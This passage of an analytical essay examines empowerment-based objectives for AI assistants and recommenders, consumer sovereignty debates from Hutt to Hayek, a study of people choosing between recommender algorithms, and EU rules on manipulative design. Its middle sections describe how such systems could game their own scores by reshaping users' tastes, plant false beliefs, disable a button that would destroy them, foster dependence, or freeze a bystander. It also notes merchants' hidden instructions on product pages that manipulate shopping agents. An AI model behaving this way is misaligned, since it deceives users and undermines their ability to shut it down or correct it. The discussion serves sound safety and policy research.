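| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Myers and colleagues also proved a link to reward. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be effective empowerment over a sufficiently long horizon, $\mathcal{J}$ the person's average reward across all the goals they might have, and $\beta$ how reliably they choose. Then

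$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, \mathcal{J}$$

so high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that the person follows the logit rule, that every state is reachable, and that possible goals are spread evenly over the states. It therefore guarantees little to a particular viewer who only ever wants documentaries.

Effective empowerment is calculated from people's actual behaviour, so it also depends on their preferences. A menu of one documentary and one comedy gives any viewer 1 bit of ordinary empowerment. But for a viewer who picks the documentary 73% of the time, effective empowerment is 0.84 bits, because an observer could partly predict the choice. If the site raises the viewer's taste for comedy by 1.5, the documentary's share drops to 38% and effective empowerment rises to 0.96 bits. It would reach its maximum of 1 bit if the site made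 the viewer indifferent between the two. A system that can change tastes could therefore raise this score without adding any films. This problem didn't arise in the kitchens, where the simulated cook had fixed habits.

Myers and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the method with real people and that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might exploit the measure.

### A coding assistant that leaves decisions to people

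Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, adapted effective empowerment to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. They reasoned that writing predictable code gives programmers little influence over the result, so an assistant should write that code and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. They cut finished programs at random points, used a language model to find the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to suggest only that continuation.

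In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they preferred this assistant to an untrained version with a length limit on its suggestions. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained version's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person instead of 333), and they were about half as long, so some of the preference may be for less interruption. When another language model played the programmer, the method nearly tripled the average success rate compared with an assistant trained in a more standard way. All the tests used competitive programming problems, and a language model wrote the programs used for training.

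This method doesn't need to estimate what the programmer is trying to build, but it does need to predict what they would write next. That is a weakness if the system influences what people do next. In the simulations, the system acted without asking when the predicted probability of a choice was above about 80%. A video site with the same rule would leave the choice to a viewer who picks comedies 62% of the time. If the way the site placed films raised that to 85%, it would start playing comedies without asking.

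### Goals that a person might have

Heitzig and Potham start from the goals a person could pursue instead of the information in their actions. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a goal is any set of states that someone might want to reach. For each goal $g$, let $C_g(s)$ be the probability that a person with that goal would reach it from state $s$, reduced a little for each step of delay. The person's power is then

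$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Heitzig and Potham suggest setting $\zeta$ to 2, which favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives 0 bits because each outcome contributes only a quarter.

Unlike plain empowerment, this measure accounts for people's mistakes. If someone follows the logit rule, the best number of options is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$. For a person who picks the better of two options 95% of the time, $\beta$ is 3 and the best menu has about 19 options. That menu gives 2.4 bits, while a menu of 100 gives 1.5 because the person would pick the wrong option more often.

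In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham trained a robot on a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, although it had no information about the person's goal.

Converting Bob to conspiracy theories would not directly raise such a system's score, because the score is a sum over every goal he might have, regardless of which one he has now. But the designer has to decide what counts as a goal. A menu of 19 comedies scores as well as a mixed menu if each film is a separate goal, but much worse if the goals are "watch a comedy" and "watch a documentary".

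The system also needs a model of how people would act if they had each goal. This model is the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, and they proved that behaviour alone can't separate it from the reward function. Leaving out the reward function doesn't make the planner easier to learn. If the model overstates how well viewers search, a site could move every documentary to page 20 and the measured power of viewers would barely fall. Heitzig and Potham similarly worry that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of people, and they call for independent attempts to break the method.

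Heitzig and Potham also expect that the system might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them coordinate. One remedy they suggest is to penalize the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the system predicts. The system would also usually let people pause it but disable a button that destroyed it, since they would permanently lose its help. A site might likewise discourage viewers from leaving once they relied on it. To reduce such dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system plan as if it might at some point start acting at random, or even against people's power. It would then gain by leaving people able to manage without it.

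### Choices that close off other choices

Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a child has fewer choices of holiday, yet nobody wants an assistant that stops people having children. Heitzig and Potham answer that their system would eventually carry out an irreversible request, because otherwise the person couldn't reach that goal at all, though it might ask for confirmation first. In their example, the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay is discounted by 1%. One confirmation raises the discounted chance that the person gets what they asked for from 0.89 to 0.96, and a second lowers it slightly. A system that gives more weight to people's later power will ask more often, which could discourage commitment.

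Their measure can also favour a binding commitment. Suppose the viewer can set a one-hour limit at six o'clock, but the site offers a cancel button, and with that button a viewer who wants to stop at seven succeeds only 30% of the time. A viewer who wants to keep watching always can. Power is then $\log_2(0.3^2 + 1^2)$, or about 0.12 bits. Without the button, power is 1 bit, because both kinds of viewer can get what they want by choosing whether to set the limit. Plain empowerment is 1 bit either way, since both outcomes remain possible.

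This result depends on treating a press of the button as a failure to reach the six o'clock goal. If the viewer has changed their mind, the button helps them. The designer therefore has to decide whether the press is a lapse or a new preference, which is the same judgement that made it hard to infer preferences from choices.

### Helping one person at another's cost

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to the grid in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They trained some assistants to maximise a user's effective empowerment and others to help the user by inferring their goal, then tested each kind on 100 random layouts. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

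| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal, and others left the bystander trapped in a corner that the user never needed to visit. Yang and colleagues think the assistants inferring goals froze the bystander because its movements interfered with the user's. The other assistants assumed that the bystander moved at random when they calculated the user's empowerment, so they had less reason to freeze it.

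To avoid harming the bystander, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where helping only the user had harmed the bystander, the combined objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward, and the researchers see no obvious way to decide how much weight each person should get.

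Heitzig and Potham build a preference for equality into the objective. They combine the power $I_h$ of each person $h$ as

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to people with little power. With $\xi = 1$, reducing one person from 1 bit to none can never be worthwhile for the sake of one other person who also starts with 1 bit. But it can be worthwhile for two others, if each ends up with more than 2 bits. To protect one user's last choice however much a million others gain, $\xi$ would have to be about 20. Heitzig and Potham accept that such strong protection may seem extreme, and defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights.

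### Learning a little about what people want

A system that treats all possible goals alike will spend effort on options that hardly anyone uses. Heitzig and Potham therefore suggest a middle ground between their method and assistance games. The system would give more weight to goals that people seem likely to have and update the weights as it observes people.

This could bring back the incentive to steer. Suppose a viewer who wants a comedy always finds one, while a viewer who wants a documentary finds one half the time. With equal weights, the sum inside the logarithm is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.25$, or about 0.63. If the system shows mostly comedies and then assigns comedy a weight of 0.9 based on the clicks, the sum rises to about 0.93 even though documentaries are no easier to find, which makes the learning process riggable.

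A developer could instead fix the weights using surveys of people who don't use the site. The system couldn't change those weights by arranging its users' choices, but it would do less for users whose goals are unusual.

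## What is left of consumer sovereignty when the system arranges the choice?

Surveying people who don't use a site would keep the site from influencing its own goals, but it would also take the decision away from the people who do use it. The economic principle of consumer sovereignty would leave the decision with users, since it holds that what companies produce and offer should answer to consumers' own choices. The economist William Harold Hutt coined the term in the 1930s as an ideal for comparing economic systems, according to Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*. By Hutt's definition, consumers are sovereign as long as they have not handed political institutions the power they exercise through their ability to demand things "or to refrain from demanding". A reviewer in 1937 could not understand this definition, but the idea is easier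 to follow as an analogy with democracy, in which buying a product is a vote for it.

Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, notes that Hutt paid only passing attention to whether consumers' choices maximise their welfare. Hutt cared more about who holds power. This makes consumer sovereignty harder to refute by showing that people choose badly, just as foolish votes don't refute democracy. Clicks on a video site resemble votes because they decide what the site shows next, but the site also chooses the options each user sees and may change what users want over time.

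### Galbraith and Hayek

Economists argued about a similar question long before recommender systems. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) attacked the idea that people's wants stay just as urgent however much they already have. Defenders of this idea could say that nobody can prove hunger is more painful than envy of a neighbour's new car. Galbraith was willing to argue on their terms, and accepted that there is a good case for satisfying even frivolous wants, except those that producers had created themselves.

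Galbraith imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware, or orange squash. If the demons come on their own, it makes sense to find him the shirts. But if he raised the demons himself, and each shirt stirs them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons. Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith* quotes his conclusion: "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants."

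Suppose an advert makes a contented man miss a watch he has never owned, which lowers his satisfaction by 5 points, and buying the watch raises it by 5. He is back where he started, minus the price, although the sale looks like a gain of 5. If the advert also made him enjoy the watch more, so that buying it raises his satisfaction by 8 points, he ends up 3 points ahead before counting the price. Galbraith's argument therefore shows that the sale is poor evidence of a gain, but it doesn't rule one out.

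Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'*, accepted that most wants do not originate with the people who have them. Hardly anyone would want novels or music if nobody had ever produced any. He argued that this doesn't make such wants unimportant, because dismissing them would mean dismissing most of culture. He added that producers try to shape tastes, but each is only one influence among many, so no single producer determines what people want.

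The example of novels refutes the broad claim that a want counts only if it comes from within. But Galbraith also made a narrower complaint that a company can create a want, satisfy it, and then cite the satisfaction to justify itself. To answer that, Hayek has to claim that no producer has enough influence for this to matter.

### When the same system persuades and measures

Hayek's point about culture still holds. Anyone who objects to a feed only because it led viewers to want comedies would have to object to libraries too, since they also lead people to want things they otherwise wouldn't.

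The claim about limited influence is weaker now. An advertiser in 1961 mostly showed everyone the same advert and looked at total sales. Suppose a company has two campaigns for comedy, and each raises the taste for comedy by 1.5 in a different half of the public. If it runs one campaign for everybody, half the viewers still pick the documentary 73% of the time and the other half pick it 38% of the time, an average of about 55%. A system that learns which campaign works on which viewer can bring the average down to 38% with the same two campaigns.

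A site learns from viewers' own responses how to present a film so that they will watch it. When a film failed in 1961, the studio could not find out why each person had stayed at home and try something different on each of them the next day. Producers who can't do this have a strong reason to make what people already want. If viewers want a documentary, a site has less reason to make one when changing how it presents a comedy is cheaper.

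Friends, schools and other sites also influence viewers' tastes, and experiments have found much larger effects on immediate choices than on lasting tastes. It would therefore be an exaggeration to say that any present system determines what people want, but Galbraith's narrower complaint doesn't depend on that claim. If a site raises a viewer's taste for comedy by 1.5 and then reports that the average value of a session has risen from 0.73 to 1.31, the increase is not evidence that the site responded to what the viewer wanted, even if other influences also shaped the viewer's tastes.

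### Choosing the algorithm

If clicks are unreliable evidence of which films people want, perhaps people could choose the recommender instead. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) traces this idea to Resnick and Varian, who in 1997 imagined shops and recommender systems as separate businesses. Fukuyama and colleagues revived it in 2020 under the name "middleware". The social network Bluesky already lets its users subscribe to different feeds.

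This only helps if people can tell a good recommender from a bad one. Schleef tested this with lotteries, whose value to each person a researcher can calculate. The final analysis covers 284 people in the United States. Schleef first measured each subject's attitude to risk, then had them make 30 choices, each from a ranked list of ten lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10.

One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the subject. The other, called the platform algorithm, also took account of what they would cost a platform. It scored each lottery by

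$$\left(\frac{CE}{10}\right)^{1-\omega} - \frac{EV}{10}$$

where $CE$ is the certain sum that the subject values as much as the lottery, $\omega$ is their aversion to risk and $EV$ is the average payout. Suppose a cautious subject is indifferent between a safe lottery that pays $4 on average and a risky one that pays $5. The platform algorithm puts the safe one first because it is cheaper to provide.

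Subjects used each algorithm for ten rounds and knew which rounds belonged to "Algorithm 1" and which to "Algorithm 2", but not how either worked. They reacted to the difference, picking the top lottery 44.6% of the time with the better algorithm and 21.3% with the platform algorithm. Even so, the platform algorithm cost them $0.70 in average payout per choice, or $0.57 after allowing for their attitudes to risk.

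Before the last ten rounds, subjects received $1 and could spend it on changing which algorithm they would get. An even chance of each was free, and every extra percentage point in favour of one cost 2 cents. The average bid was $0.14 for the better algorithm. Bids rose by only about 8 cents for each extra dollar that a subject had gained per choice from the better algorithm, which is not significantly different from zero. (Schleef had put the figure at about 15 cents in an earlier draft, with a slightly different sample and method.)

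The prices make it hard to show that people undervalue good recommendations. Spending the full dollar raised the chance of getting the better algorithm from 50% to 100%, so it bought only half of the gain from that algorithm. Because the bonus depended on just one of the ten rounds, a gain of $0.70 per choice made that half worth 35 cents. A bid could pay for itself only if the gain exceeded $2, which it never did, whatever a person's attitude to risk. The most profitable bid was therefore zero for everyone, and someone who understood this would not have bid more when the gain was larger.

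The bids in the wrong direction are more informative. In the earlier draft, 88 of 298 subjects paid to make the platform algorithm more likely, more than a third of those who paid anything. In the final version, the most risk-seeking subjects bid the most, nearly $0.40 on average, though the group was small, so that average is uncertain. Yet people with extreme attitudes to risk lost relatively little once Schleef allowed for those attitudes. Subjects took about 18 seconds per choice with either algorithm, so saving time doesn't explain the bids.

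Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers, and expects the problem to be worse in real shops, where products differ in more ways than lotteries do. But real users may also have reviews, expert tests and months of experience. The experiment tested how people choose between two unexplained algorithms after ten rounds with each, which is close to the choice they would face on a settings page without useful descriptions.

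### Who arranges the choice of algorithm

Schleef tried to keep this choice neutral. The slider had no default position, favouring either algorithm took equal effort, and their colours varied at random. A company that offers a choice between its own feed and a rival's has no reason to be so careful. It could give its own feed the better slot, which can reverse a viewer's choice of feed just as it reversed their choice of film. Letting viewers choose between ways of choosing a feed wouldn't help, because somebody would have to design that page too, which is the reason Bernheim and Rangel gave.

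Someone has to arrange every choice, including the choice of recommender, but it can be someone who gains nothing from the result. A regulator could require the feeds to appear in random order, at equal size, with descriptions that users have tested. It also helps that people choose a recommender much less often than they choose a film. A site that sees a hundred clicks a week from someone can learn what sways them, but it can learn very little from one decision a year about feeds. However, people also get very little practice at a decision they make so rarely.

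Letting people choose between feeds, rather than between items in a feed, doesn't undo influence that has already happened. Bob, now a conspiracy theorist, would probably pick the feed with the most conspiracy theories.

### Rivals, controls and exits

Competing recommenders could restore some of what Hayek relied on, because several systems with different aims would influence the same person. How well this works depends on what the recommenders compete for. Two feeds that earn money from attention may just get better at holding it. Competition over recommendations can also leave buyers no better off. Schleef describes a model by Kaye in which personalisation matches people with products that suit them better, and sellers respond by raising prices until the benefit is gone.

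A third-party recommender also needs data, but past purchases on a large platform may reflect rankings that favoured the platform's own products. Schleef points out that even an unbiased algorithm may struggle to produce unbiased rankings from such data. To correct for this, the third party would need the platform's records of what it displayed.

Users can judge a control over a single feature more easily than a choice between whole algorithms. Someone who turns off autoplay can see what has changed, which is not true of someone who switches from Algorithm 1 to Algorithm 2. These controls mostly help people who already want to watch less, and they do little for someone who has come to want more.

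Leaving a site altogether is the closest thing to Hutt's power to refrain. It puts pressure on the site only if people want to leave and can do so without losing much. A feed that makes its viewers fonder of what it shows also makes them less likely to leave, even when leaving is easy.

### Choice engines

People could ask an AI system to choose for them instead of comparing recommenders themselves. In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), Sunstein argues that such systems, which he calls choice engines, could save people time and money and protect their health. A car buyer, for example, might not know what the fuel will cost over ten years, or might give too little weight to future costs. A choice engine could estimate the fuel cost and recommend a car that suits the buyer, who could still ignore the recommendation.

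Sunstein himself raises two objections to choice engines. The people who build one may be ignorant or self-interested and could use it to exploit the biases it was meant to correct, and the AI may have biases of its own. Sugden's objection to fuel-economy standards also applies, since somebody has to decide that the buyer's neglect of fuel costs is a mistake rather than a preference. A choice engine that learns what people like from a feed's records will serve whatever tastes the feed produced.

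Another problem is that an optional choice engine could mainly serve people who would have chosen much the same product without it. The people whom the insurance software would have influenced most were less likely to ask for its advice, and Bundorf and colleagues warn about how the benefits of such advice would be distributed.

The European Commission's draft Digital Fairness Act of November 2026 covers software that makes contracts for consumers. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that users would decide at the start whether to confirm every purchase, only some or none. But if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the user had decided. A user's decision to skip confirmation could therefore apply to an agent funded by subscriptions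 but not to one funded by commissions.

This gives companies a reason to build agents without conflicts of interest. The confirmation is weaker protection, because the user approves or rejects a product that the agent selected and may never see the alternatives. William Fry also notes that the proposal's ban on manipulative interfaces covers deceiving consumers but does not mention merchants who manipulate the agent, for example with hidden instructions on a product page.

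### Where the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act already restricts some of this. It has banned manipulative and deceptive AI techniques since 2 February 2025, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A site that gets people to watch a comedy by putting it at the top of the page falls far short of these conditions.

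The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, even if no harm results. It also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, although this need not be the default. Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports that Facebook and Instagram may be breaking the act, according to a preliminary finding that the Commission made in July 2026. The finding concerns their use of autoplay, endless scrolling, personalised recommendations and notifications.

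The Digital Fairness Act would go further, but in early December 2026 it was still a proposal. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the existing design rule applies only to platforms and leaves out practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. The new rule would apply to every trader with an online interface and come with a list of practices that are always unfair, such as fake notifications and pre-ticked boxes for extra products. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. This matters for free feeds, whose viewers never buy anything.

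For features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling, the proposal mainly requires an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered turning these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Of the people who told the Commission they wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% favoured letting consumers opt in. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt objects that an off switch in the settings makes users responsible for resisting a design intended to undermine their choice. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen answered that many consumers want these features, and that "for adults, we want choice and transparency".

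Both sides appeal to consumer sovereignty, and people could choose whether to have autoplay under either rule, but the rules differ in what a regulator could learn from the choice. People who leave autoplay on when it is the default may want it or may never have thought about it. If it is off by default and they turn it on, that is better evidence that they want it, provided the site hasn't pestered them into it. The proposal would help prevent such pestering because it lists repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision as an unfair practice.

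These rules imply different standards of welfare, though none of them states one.

| Rule | What a regulator would check | Standard implied |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on manipulation | Whether the technique changed an informed decision and caused serious harm | What people would choose if informed, unless little is at stake |
| Digital Services Act: interface design | Whether the design impairs free and informed decisions | What people would choose if informed and free from pressure |
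| Digital Services Act: feed without profiling | Whether the option exists | Opportunity |
| Digital Fairness Act: listed practices | Whether the trader used one | A fair process, whatever people chose |
| Digital Fairness Act: off switches | Whether they are accessible and work | Opportunity, with sovereignty over the system instead of each film |
| Digital Fairness Act: agents with conflicts | Whether the agent disclosed the conflict and asked | Loyalty to the user |

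Tests that ask what people would otherwise have decided need a baseline, and the laws do not say how far back it should go. Suppose a regulator is assessing the site that has raised a viewer's taste for comedy by 1.5. If the regulator compares today's page with a neutral page, the viewer picks comedy 62% of the time on both, so the page has distorted nothing. If the baseline is instead the viewer's taste without months of comedies, the viewer would have picked comedy 27% of the time. These tests suit a misleading offer on a particular day much better than a slow change in taste.

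Personalised influence may also escape a legal test based on the average consumer. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says that authorities would generally judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer it reaches, or on the average member of a group it targets. A system that finds a different weakness in each person could sway many people without using any one practice that would sway the average person. The proposal partly allows for this by treating personal circumstances as a possible source of vulnerability. But according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, its article on personalised advertising omits a broader ban on such advertising when it exploits vulnerabilities, which the Commission's own impact assessment had favoured.

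The proposal would also let courts and authorities order companies to disclose how an online practice works. Companies often test versions of a feed on randomly chosen groups of users, and the records of those tests could show how a design changed people's choices. However, only a test that ran for months could reveal a change in taste.
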